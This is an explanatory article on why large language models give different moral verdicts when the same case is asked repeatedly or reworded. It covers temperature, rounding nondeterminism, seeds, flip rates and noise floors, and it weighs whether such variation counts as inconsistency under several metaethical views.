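# Run-to-run variability in AI moral verdicts, and whether it is a form of inconsistency

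## What it means for an AI judge to give different verdicts on one case

Run-to-run variability in moral verdicts is the tendency of an AI system to reach different moral conclusions when asked the same question more than once. The systems discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model starts from a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Software then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A run is one complete answer to one prompt, begun with no memory of earlier answers. Two runs on the same prompt can differ because the software usually picks fragments partly by chance. The temperature setting controls how often it picks something other than the most probable fragment.

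When an AI judge is given the same case more than once, its answers often differ only in wording. The variation matters for ethics when it changes the verdict, meaning the moral conclusion an answer states, such as "wrong" or "not at fault", apart from the reasons for it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. They found that all but one test models on the verdicts they give, but only 28 check whether those verdicts stay the same across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

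Suppose a researcher asks a model whether an employee who noticed a harmless mistake in a colleague's work was wrong to say nothing. The researcher allows two labels, "wrong" and "not wrong", and sends the identical prompt 100 times. In this hypothetical case, the model answers "wrong" in 70 runs and "not wrong" in 30.

### Measuring the spread

A model's verdict distribution on a case is how often it gives each verdict over many runs, here 0.7 and 0.3. The distribution is used in place of a single verdict for the model, and it cannot be determined from one run.

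A convenient summary is pairwise disagreement, the chance that two runs drawn at random give different verdicts. Two draws both come out "wrong" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both "not wrong" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Whatever remains is disagreement:

1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 1 − 0.58 = 0.42

In general, the chance that two runs disagree is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of runs giving each label. With two labels, it ranges from 0, when every run agrees, to 0.5, when the runs split evenly. A 70% majority gives 0.42, which is higher than many people would guess. If two employees each ask the model once about the same silence, they have about a four in ten chance of getting opposite answers.

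Another measure is normalized entropy, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva use in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). To calculate it, they multiply each share by its logarithm, add up the results, reverse the sign and divide by the logarithm of the number of labels on offer. The score ranges from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even spread. The invented case scores 0.88 with its two labels, but it would score 0.38 if the prompt had offered five labels and three had gone unused. Pairwise disagreement is 0.42 either way, which makes it easier to compare across studies.

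Researchers can estimate the distribution in two practical ways. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to social pressure on 78 moral dilemmas, uses the probabilities a model assigns to the first fragment of its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not expose those probabilities, so the study instead collects 20 independent runs per dilemma from that model. Reading the probabilities is exact and takes little compute, but it captures the verdict only if the verdict comes before any written reasoning. Collecting runs works for any model but is noisy. Twenty runs on the invented case would typically put the share of "wrong" anywhere between 50% and 90%. Three runs would all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and a researcher who stopped there could easily record the model's verdict as stable.

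### Where two verdicts can part ways

The simplest case is when a model gives different verdicts on an identical prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports how often models repeated their answers when given the same moral prompts again later. Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Luna did so 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. By that standard, a 70/30 split is well above the usual noise. But these figures are averages over many prompts, so there could still be a few badly split cases among many unanimous ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did find that instability concentrates in morally ambiguous dilemmas.

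Rewording a case is a separate source of variation in verdicts, even when it adds no moral fact, as when someone writes "slip" for "mistake" or lists "not wrong" before "wrong". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing a detail about the weather, flipped the verdict 7.5% of the time, and retelling the story from a different point of view flipped it 24.3% of the time.

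Those flip rates need a baseline, because testing a new wording means running the model again, and some verdicts would have changed on a second run anyway. Suppose a new wording leaves the invented case at exactly 70/30. A researcher who compares one run before the edit with one run after it will still see a flip 42% of the time. The rate at which verdicts differ between runs of an unchanged prompt is the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it at 4% to 13%, depending on the model, so changes of viewpoint produce flip rates clearly above the noise floor, while small edits hardly exceed it.

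Deciding that a rewording adds no moral fact also takes judgment. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. Still, a first-person confession and a third-person report can lead a reader to different guesses about the narrator's sincerity, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves suggest that viewpoint works as such a cue. So part of the 24.3% may be a response to something that could matter morally.

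Verdicts can also differ between copies and versions of a model. Giving two copies of one model the same prompt is equivalent to asking one copy twice. Other differences arise when the copies have had different earlier conversations or instructions, or when the developer replaces one version with the next. Models from different families disagree too. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models and found high overall agreement on moral verdicts when they answered without extended reasoning (0.781 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The disagreements were mostly on cases that moral philosophers also dispute, such as torture to find a ticking bomb. When copies disagree, it depends on what counts as a judge whether one judge is wavering or two judges are disagreeing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) lists the base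 model, the single running instance and the persona as candidates.

### What "inconsistent" can mean

Calling the 70/30 model inconsistent is not much help without more detail. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found that there is no commonly agreed definition of consistency and that some of the definitions in use contradict one another. At least three complaints could apply to the invented case.

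One is that the model asserts a claim and its denial together. Aristotle's classic objection is that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* distinguishes a version of this principle about things in the world from versions about belief and about assertion. An answer that read "her silence is wrong, and it is not wrong" would violate the version about assertion, but none of the 100 answers does this. Each gives one verdict and may support it with coherent reasons.

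Another complaint is that the model asserts the claim on one occasion and denies it on another. The difference in dates doesn't excuse this, because in the version of Aristotle's principle that is about things, "at the same time" restricts when the act has the property, not when somebody asserts that it does. All 100 answers concern the same act in the same circumstances, and the model asserts in 70 of them that her silence is wrong and in 30 that it is not. Any one answer can be true, but they cannot all be true. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of answers, 2,100 (70 × 30) are contradictory. An inspector who checked each answer on its own would never find this fault. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Position* that many failures of language models are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing responses to different inputs. The same holds for responses to one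 input.

Checking for contradiction, though, doesn't show how much the answers vary. One "not wrong" alongside 99 answers of "wrong" makes the set contradictory, just as an even split does. Pairwise disagreement, the share of answer pairs that differ, is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Contradiction across occasions is also not always a fault, since people often should change their moral views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, contrast moral judgment with taste because nobody objects if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but a person who calls capital punishment immoral today and not immoral tomorrow should explain the change. A good reason justifies it. If the employee learns that her colleague's mistake will cost a client money, a judge can reasonably move from "not wrong" to "wrong" because the facts of the case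 have changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also accept changes that come from further reflection or from discussion with other people.

Neither excuse applies to the 100 runs. Every run starts from the same facts, and none can revise an earlier answer because none has access to one. Perhaps the 70 answers emphasize honesty between colleagues and the 30 emphasize tact. Both considerations were available in every run, so the difference in reasons is part of the variation and does not justify it. In this respect, the runs look more like 100 people each answering once than one person changing her mind. That distinction may matter less than it seems to, however. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that someone who gives incompatible verdicts at different times in effect disagrees with herself, and that this challenges the trustworthiness of her judgments at least as much as disagreement between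 equally competent people does.

The remaining complaint is that the model treats like cases differently. Suppose two employees at two firms keep quiet about two equally harmless mistakes, and the model answers "wrong" to one and "not wrong" to the other. The verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different acts. The complaint needs a further premise, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Most philosophers accept something like it. The legal version, that courts should decide like cases alike, has had defenders since Aristotle, but critics have dismissed it as empty or as a tool of oppression, as Johnson and Jordan (2025) note in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are alike. Repeating an identical prompt removes most of that difficulty, so it is also the cleanest test of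 this complaint.

Studies do not always distinguish between the complaints. For *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote three prompts for each moral scenario within each of three ethical traditions, gave them to three models, translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst combination of tradition and scenario. Because the three prompts brought out slightly different moral tensions, some of these contradictions may be different answers to different questions rather than a model denying what it had asserted before. The models were also small (7 to 20 billion parameters), so the 78% should not be taken as an estimate for the strongest current systems.

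None of this shows that the model ought to be consistent. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that it is unclear why language models should have to be logically coherent at all, since their training text comes from many sources that are inconsistent with each other. A critic of the 70/30 model has to explain what goes wrong when its verdicts conflict, and the explanation depends on what a moral verdict is.

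### Three accounts of a moral verdict

Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this as the common core and notes that some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought and practice. On these accounts, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would accept, which raises most sharply the question of which of the two groups of answers in the invented case is mistaken.

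Constructivists agree that moral questions can have correct answers but deny that those answers exist independently of our reasoning. They hold that moral truth is determined by what follows from a practical standpoint or from a suitable procedure of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard on how this differs from the kind of realism she opposes. Such a realist thinks a procedure is correct because it tracks independent moral facts, whereas Korsgaard thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

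Expressivists hold that calling something wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan to avoid the act, and does not primarily describe a fact. This view can still require consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* recounts an argument by R. M. Hare, an early ally of the view, that it is irrational to commend one thing but not another with exactly the same properties.

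The invented case raises two questions. The first is whether people, too, would give a different verdict on the employee's silence if asked again a week later. The second is whether a 70/30 distribution of verdicts is a defect, and if so what kind, under realism, constructivism or expressivism about moral verdicts.

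## Why repeated runs differ, and by how much

Two runs on the same prompt can end in different verdicts mainly because the software picks each word or part of a word partly at random. Computers also round numbers when they calculate the probabilities behind each pick, and the rounding can differ between runs, so some variation remains even when a user turns off the random picking.

### What temperature does to a split verdict

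A model first gives every possible next fragment a raw score, and a rule called the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores and T is the temperature, the probability of fragment i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all possible fragments. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the gaps between scores matter. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps, which favors the leading fragment, and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

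Suppose the model's whole answer in the silent employee case is a single choice between "wrong" and "not wrong", and that it chooses "wrong" in 70% of runs at T = 1. The odds on "wrong" are then 7 to 3, or about 2.33, so its raw score is higher than that of "not wrong" by ln 2.33, or 0.85. Dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.4 the odds become 2.33 to the power 2.5, about 8.3 to 1, and "wrong" comes up in 89% of runs.

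| Temperature | Share of "wrong" | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 89% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

The raw scores are the same in every row. A researcher who sent the prompt 100 times at T = 0.1 would almost certainly get "wrong" every time and might conclude that the model's verdict is firm. But "wrong" still leads by the same 0.85, and lowering the temperature involves no further weighing of honesty against tact. It only hides the split, and at T = 0.01 even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

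This also means that a verdict distribution is specific to a model and a temperature. T = 1 is arguably the reference point because it leaves the scores unscaled, but the studies below use several temperatures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

The calculation gets harder when the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because temperature then affects every fragment of the reasoning. Each verdict's share is the probability of each possible line of reasoning times the probability of that verdict given that line, summed over all lines. Suppose that at T = 1 the model opens with tact in 30% of runs, honesty in 25%, duty to the employer in 25% and the colleague's chance to learn in 20%, and that tact always leads to "not wrong" while the other openings always lead to "wrong". The split is still 70/30, but tact is the most probable opening, so lower temperatures favor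 "not wrong". The share of "wrong" falls to 62% at T = 0.4 and to about 25% at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the model answers "not wrong" every time.

In this example, lowering the temperature turns the minority verdict into the only verdict. Real reasoning has hundreds of points where the text could go another way, so nobody can calculate the effect with a formula. Researchers have to collect runs at the temperature people will use.

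### Why a temperature of zero does not remove the variation

The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead picks the most probable fragment every time. That removes chance from the selection, yet people who use commercial models at T = 0 still get different answers to the same prompt.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

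Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes run-to-run changes in the order of additions, and therefore in rounding, to the way servers group requests. To save time, a server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The routines that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, even though no information passes between them. A common alternative explanation is that a chip does many additions in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. The post rejects this for the computations that produce a language model's answers, because the same multiplication of the same data on one chip gave exactly the same result a thousand times.

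Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines are slower. In a test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard ones.

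Both birthplaces are correct, so the 80 texts may well have agreed on every fact. The experiment measured differences in wording, so its rate can't be applied to moral verdicts. When the verdict is a single fragment, rounding at T = 0 can change it only if the leading options are almost tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. The invented case, where "wrong" leads 70 to 30, is far from a tie. When reasoning comes first, however, a near tie anywhere in the text can change the argument that follows, and the verdict may change too. Joshi and colleagues cite tests in which a model's accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between runs at T = 0, so the effect can extend to conclusions as well as wording.

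Rounding matters above T = 0 too, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They gave four small open models (8 to 12 billion parameters) questions from a general-knowledge test, mixed each question into batches with other prompts, and recorded the probability of every candidate fragment over 50 runs. The raw scores varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8.

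The pattern follows from softmax. With two options at T = 1, a small change in the gap between their scores moves the probability p by about p × (1 − p) times that change. The multiplier is 0.21 when p is 0.7 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same rounding error shifts the probability of a 70% verdict about twenty times as much as that of a 99% verdict.

Rounding noise barely changes the probabilities of most fragments. Fu and colleagues found that about 90% of the candidates' probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the candidates had probabilities close to 0, though, so these figures understate the effect on a split verdict. Even so, a shift from 70% to 65% would be hard to detect with 100 runs, because the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Rounding noise can also change which fragment is most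 probable, which changing the temperature never does.

### What a fixed seed does

Some services let users set a seed, the starting number for the software's sequence of pseudo-random draws. Reusing a seed repeats the same draws. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7, and the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "wrong" if the number is below 0.7. If a seed produces 0.83, the answer is "not wrong", the less likely verdict, and it will be the same on all 100 repetitions with that seed. The model's probability for "wrong" is still 0.7, and about 70% of other seeds would have produced "wrong".

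Nor does the seed control rounding. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" output when requests share a seed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output is the wrong goal for language models because it hides how uncertain the model is. They recommend distributional reproducibility instead, meaning that each answer's share of the runs stays the same when someone repeats the whole set. That seems the right target for moral verdicts, since a user who always gets the same answer can't tell from it that the model was close to giving the opposite one. But they oppose deterministic computing more than this argument requires. A researcher with exactly repeatable arithmetic can still sample with 100 different seeds and see the 70/30 split, and someone else can then reproduce all 100 runs.

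### How often a repeated case gets the same verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured repeat-run variation before they changed the wording of any dilemma. Their 2,939 cases were posts from January to March 2025, a period chosen to reduce the chance that the models had seen the posts in training. The prompt asked for a verdict first, then a one-paragraph explanation. It offered five labels: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict. Four models each judged every case three times at a temperature of 0.4, which produced 35,268 verdicts. They also collected 15 runs per model on 200 randomly chosen cases.

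From those 15 runs they calculated normalized entropy, on which unanimity scores 0 and the 70/30 case scores 0.38 with five labels.

| Model | Cases with the same verdict in all three runs | Mean normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.2% | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% | 0.157 |

The noise floor of 4% to 13% is 100% minus the middle column. It counts every case in which any of the three runs differed, so it is higher than the rate at which two runs disagree. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. The chance that two runs disagree is therefore about two thirds of the noise floor, or roughly 3% for GPT-4.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V3.

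Those rates are far below the 42% of the invented case, partly because the temperature was low. The single-choice calculation roughly applies here because the models gave their verdicts before their explanations. A case that splits 70/30 at T = 1 would split 89/11 at T = 0.4, and three runs would then agree 71% of the time, compared with 37% at T = 1. Some of the cases that looked unanimous were therefore probably split, and the same models would have given conflicting verdicts more often at T = 1.

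These averages, too, could hide some badly split cases. A single stray verdict in 15 runs produces a normalized entropy of about 0.15. DeepSeek V3's mean of 0.157 could come from one stray verdict on nearly every case, or from a 70/30 split on four cases in ten and unanimity on the rest. A user asking about one of those split cases would be much worse off than one asking about a case with a single stray verdict.

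The evidence suggests that verdict changes are concentrated in cases where repeated runs disagree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether a case's entropy predicts how often its verdict flips when someone rewords it. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and used run 1 as the baseline verdict, so that one stray answer could not inflate both measures. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. Using fitted curves, they estimated that the chance of a flip is 15% to 25% when entropy is about 0.05, and 35% to 55% when it is 0.4. A case about as split as the silent employee's is thus roughly twice as likely to flip as a nearly unanimous one. Entropy is a useful warning, but even a verdict that is nearly unanimous across runs may change when the case is reworded.

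These four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

### Newer models and finer scales

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, give figures for more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. In the scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B once smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly, and the models rated how responsible Patient B was for the behavior, for the illness and for not getting the kidney. Each configuration answered each scenario in 10 separate sessions at T = 1.

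For each question, the researchers measured how often each configuration gave its own most common rating. The median across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question, far above the 20% that random choice would give on the five-point scale and the 14% it would give on the seven-point scale. Ratings still often differed between runs. Two runs give different ratings at least 27% of the time when the most common rating has an 84% share, and at least 47% of the time when it has a 63% share.

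These rates are much higher than the 3% to 9% on the Reddit dilemmas, but they don't show that newer models are less stable, because the temperature was higher and the rating scales were finer. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a different rating even though most people would call it the same verdict, so a model with a steady verdict can look unsteady. A low temperature can have the opposite effect and make an unsteady model look steady.

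In each session, the model also answered many scenarios with its earlier answers still in context, so the sessions weren't runs in the strict sense. When Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiment with each question in a fresh prompt, average ratings shifted by about half a point, and the main findings about responsibility and allocation stayed the same.

Conversation history is a bigger problem in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, a 2026 conference paper by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues. They asked six chatbots to rate the wrongness of 90 short scenarios in each of five rounds, all within five hours. The scenarios come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes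 from differences between scenarios rather than changes between rounds. A chatbot that repeated all its ratings exactly would score 1. GPT-4 scored highest at 0.77 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lowest at 0.51, so about half the variation in Gemini's ratings came from changes between rounds.

Those changes could have had more than one cause. The 90 scenarios appeared in a different order in each round, so the models met the same scenario after different earlier questions. The paper reports a temperature of 0, but the researchers used the chatbots' public web pages, which don't normally let users set the temperature. The scores combine order effects with whatever sampling the chatbots used, so they can't show how often a model would change its rating if nothing else changed.

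### When the distribution itself moves

All these measurements assume that a model's distribution of verdicts is stable. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found a case in which it changed. He was repeating a study in which Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl gave OpenAI's models the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The prompt contains the name of the problem, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and a request for a yes or no and the number of deaths. Himmelreich sent it 1,000 times to each of four models, and did the same with the footbridge dilemma, where saving the five requires pushing a man to his death.

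When Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the trolley prompt on March 5, 2026, it answered "yes" 30.3% of the time. On March 14 he sent the same prompt to the same version 100 times, and it answered "yes" 14% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop, because if the true share were 30%, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 100 runs would produce 14 or fewer "yes" answers. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier found 41.5% with the same prompt and version. Himmelreich reports that the shares were stable within each session and suggests that OpenAI may have changed the safety filters that operate outside the model, but he had not recorded the identifier that might have confirmed a change in the serving system.

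Runs from a single day would not have shown this, however many there were. A thousand requests are enough to estimate a share of 30% to within about 3 percentage points, but the estimate applies only to the system as it was that day.

On March 14, GPT-4o answered "yes" in 14% of runs and "no" in 17%, refused to answer in 21%, and discussed the problem without a clear answer in the remaining 48%. Pairwise disagreement across these four outcomes is 0.68. Much of that variation was in whether the model gave a verdict, though "yes" and "no" were almost level among the runs that did. Himmelreich argues that the refusals were a reaction to being asked for advice, because the model almost always approved of pulling the lever when he asked whether it was morally permissible.

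### Whether the variation gathers in contested cases

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Where that pattern holds, variation in a model's verdicts marks questions that divide thoughtful people, on which a user should be careful anyway. Some models, however, had clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios too, and the commercial models tended to agree with one another there.

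Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also interpret high-entropy cases as ones where several judgments are plausible. This risks circularity, because the entropy comes from the model's own answers and not from how people judged the case. Their analysis of models that write out their reasoning provides better support. When one model stopped to recheck its conclusion on a dilemma, other models did so on the same dilemma 85.2% of the time, which suggests that some cases are difficult across models and not simply because of one model's quirks.

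*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people, and the results are less reassuring. It used 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and gave each model the full set 60 times at T = 1. Across the 14 choices, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority of respondents. The corresponding share for the models ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama therefore gave nearly the same answer every time to choices that divided people about 83 to 17 on average.

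Dickerson and colleagues also let the models express indecision, for instance by flipping a coin, but the models did so rarely, and much less often than people. By contrast, the models in the later study by Hosseini and colleagues chose "decide randomly" in 82.6% of trials. This is probably because the patients in that study were identical except for Patient B's past behavior, which the models treated as an unfair basis for choosing. In the earlier study, differences such as age gave the models a reason to prefer one patient.

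A model that recommends a coin flip in every run is also consistent, because "decide randomly" is a verdict about what fairness requires. Most configurations gave that verdict almost every time. People were much more divided on the same question, with 67.6% giving the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2% giving it to the other patient and the rest choosing to randomize.

Contested dilemmas do not reliably produce varied verdicts, and the amount of variation depends heavily on the model. Philosophers have argued over the footbridge dilemma for decades, yet GPT-4o answered "no" in 97% to 100% of Himmelreich's runs. When he described the scenario in full, GPT-4o never said "yes" in 100 runs, whereas o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, said "yes" in 43 and refused in 30.

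The ratings studies are also mixed. On the five-point scale, the models in the healthcare study rated a patient's responsibility for smoking more consistently (84%) than his responsibility for being denied a kidney (68%), which is the more disputed claim. But in the part of the study that used a seven-point scale, ratings of responsibility for the behavior were the least consistent (63%), and ratings of whether it was the patient's own fault that he missed out were the most consistent (73%). Oliver and colleagues found that ratings were most consistent on sanctity and least consistent on loyalty and authority, even though they cite evidence that views about sanctity vary more across cultures than views about care and fairness do. This pattern may be partly a statistical effect, since the intraclass correlation falls when all scenarios receive similar ratings, even if those ratings change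 little between runs.

Variation between runs is only a partial guide to how difficult a case is. Obvious cases do seem to produce little variation, so a wide spread of verdicts is a fair sign that a case is difficult, provided the spread isn't mostly refusals. But unanimous runs show only that the model leans strongly toward one verdict at that temperature, not that the moral question is settled. A model varies when its scores for the competing verdicts are close, and training can pull those scores apart on a question that still divides people.

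## Experiments that change the wording but not the case

Repeating a prompt shows how often a model gives the same verdict on one description of a case. But people with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words, so several research teams have kept the facts of a case fixed, changed how the prompt presents them, and counted how often the verdict flips.

### What a flip rate measures

A raw count of flips includes the noise floor, the flips that repetition alone would produce. Suppose the model calls the employee's silence "wrong" in 70% of runs when the prompt lists "wrong" first, but in only 40% when it lists "not wrong" first. One run of each prompt will then give different verdicts with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Two runs of the same prompt disagree 42% of the time with the first wording and 48% with the other, an average of 45%. The remaining 0.09 is the square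 of 0.3, the shift in the share of "wrong". With two labels this always holds:

flip rate between two prompts = average pairwise disagreement within each prompt + (shift in share)²

Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate leaves the square of the shift, so small shifts are hard to detect. A change of wording that moves the share of runs giving a particular verdict by 10 points adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. An average excess of 4 points over the noise floor could mean a 20-point shift on every case, or a complete reversal on 4% of cases and no effect on the rest.

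Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 11 variants of each Reddit dilemma. On a smaller sample, they also changed how the prompt asks for a verdict.

| Change | Flip rate, all models | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 7.5% | 7.1% to 8.2% |
| Persuasive additions | 10.8% | 10.0% to 12.1% |
| Retelling from a new point of view | 24.3% | 17.2% to 30.2% |
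| Reasons before the verdict | 22.8% | 13% to 30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 11% to 39% |
| Free-form advice, no labels | 55.0% | 47% to 69% |

The top three rows and the bottom three are not directly comparable, because the top three cover all 2,939 dilemmas, while the bottom three, the protocol rates, come from 100 unedited dilemmas that the researchers chose so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among four categories. Verdicts that blame the other party are by far the most stable, and they make up 55.6% of the verdicts on the full set but a quarter of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the smaller one. The protocol rates would probably be lower on typical posts, so the paper's claim that protocol choices "dominate all other factors" is stronger than this comparison supports.

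### Small edits and the noise floor

Gemini made the small edits by removing a sentence, changing a detail such as the time of day, or adding an irrelevant remark. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the resulting 7.5% flip rate is largely within the noise floor of 4% to 13%. But GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3% is nearly twice its own noise floor of 3.9%.

The comparison also uses two different statistics. The noise floor is the share of cases in which three runs of the original prompt were not unanimous. A flip is a single run on the edited text that differs from the majority verdict of those three runs. Three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one more run is to differ from their majority. In the 70/30 case, three runs disagree 63% of the time, but a fourth run of the same prompt differs from their majority only 39% of the time.

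If p is the share of the less common of two verdicts, the chance that three runs are not unanimous is 3p(1 − p). The chance that a fourth run differs from their majority is p(1 − p) × [1 + 4p(1 − p)]. The ratio of the second chance to the first rises from about one third, when p is tiny, to two thirds, when the verdicts split evenly. A fair floor for the flip rates is therefore between one third and two thirds of the published floor.

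| Model | Flip rate after small edits | Published noise floor | Like-for-like floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1% to 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3% to 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5% to 8.9% |

Three of the four models exceed the top of their range by a modest 1 to 6 percentage points, so small edits seem to flip some verdicts that repetition alone would not.

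Some of the edits may have changed relevant details. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten dilemmas for unintended changes. One marked 19 and the other marked 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they both marked only one of the same dilemmas. One edit that flipped the verdicts of at least three of the four models removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image, where those facts could matter. But another edit that flipped at least three models' verdicts only added that the weather was unusually warm for the season. Overall, adding an irrelevant sentence flipped verdicts about as often (8.1%) as removing one (7.9%), so lost facts probably don't explain all the flips.

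### Retelling the story

The 24.3% figure is the average for two rewrites. A third-person version that called the narrator "the main person" flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and a first-person version flipped 21.3%. The first-person version kept the original posts' narration but removed references to Reddit and replaced the forum's standard question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?". The models also received new instructions and labels to match.

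That is a different moral question, because someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole. Changing the question and the labels while keeping the same narrator flipped 21.3% of verdicts, so most of the 24.3% can't be attributed to a change of narrator. The third-person version also changed the labels, and its flip rate was only 6 points higher.

Among the flips from retelling, 1,852 moved the narrator from cleared to blamed and 1,254 moved the other way. This difference could be because models favor whoever is speaking to them or because "at fault" is an easier standard to meet. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the narrator but keeps the question and the labels the same.

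### Adding a plea or a confession

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added single sentences meant to push the verdict in a particular direction. In some versions the narrator admitted this wasn't the first time, or reported that friends thought she had overreacted. In others she insisted she had done nothing wrong, or said that the other person always behaves like this. An admission of repeated behavior flipped the most verdicts (12.1%), and support from friends flipped the fewest (9.1%).

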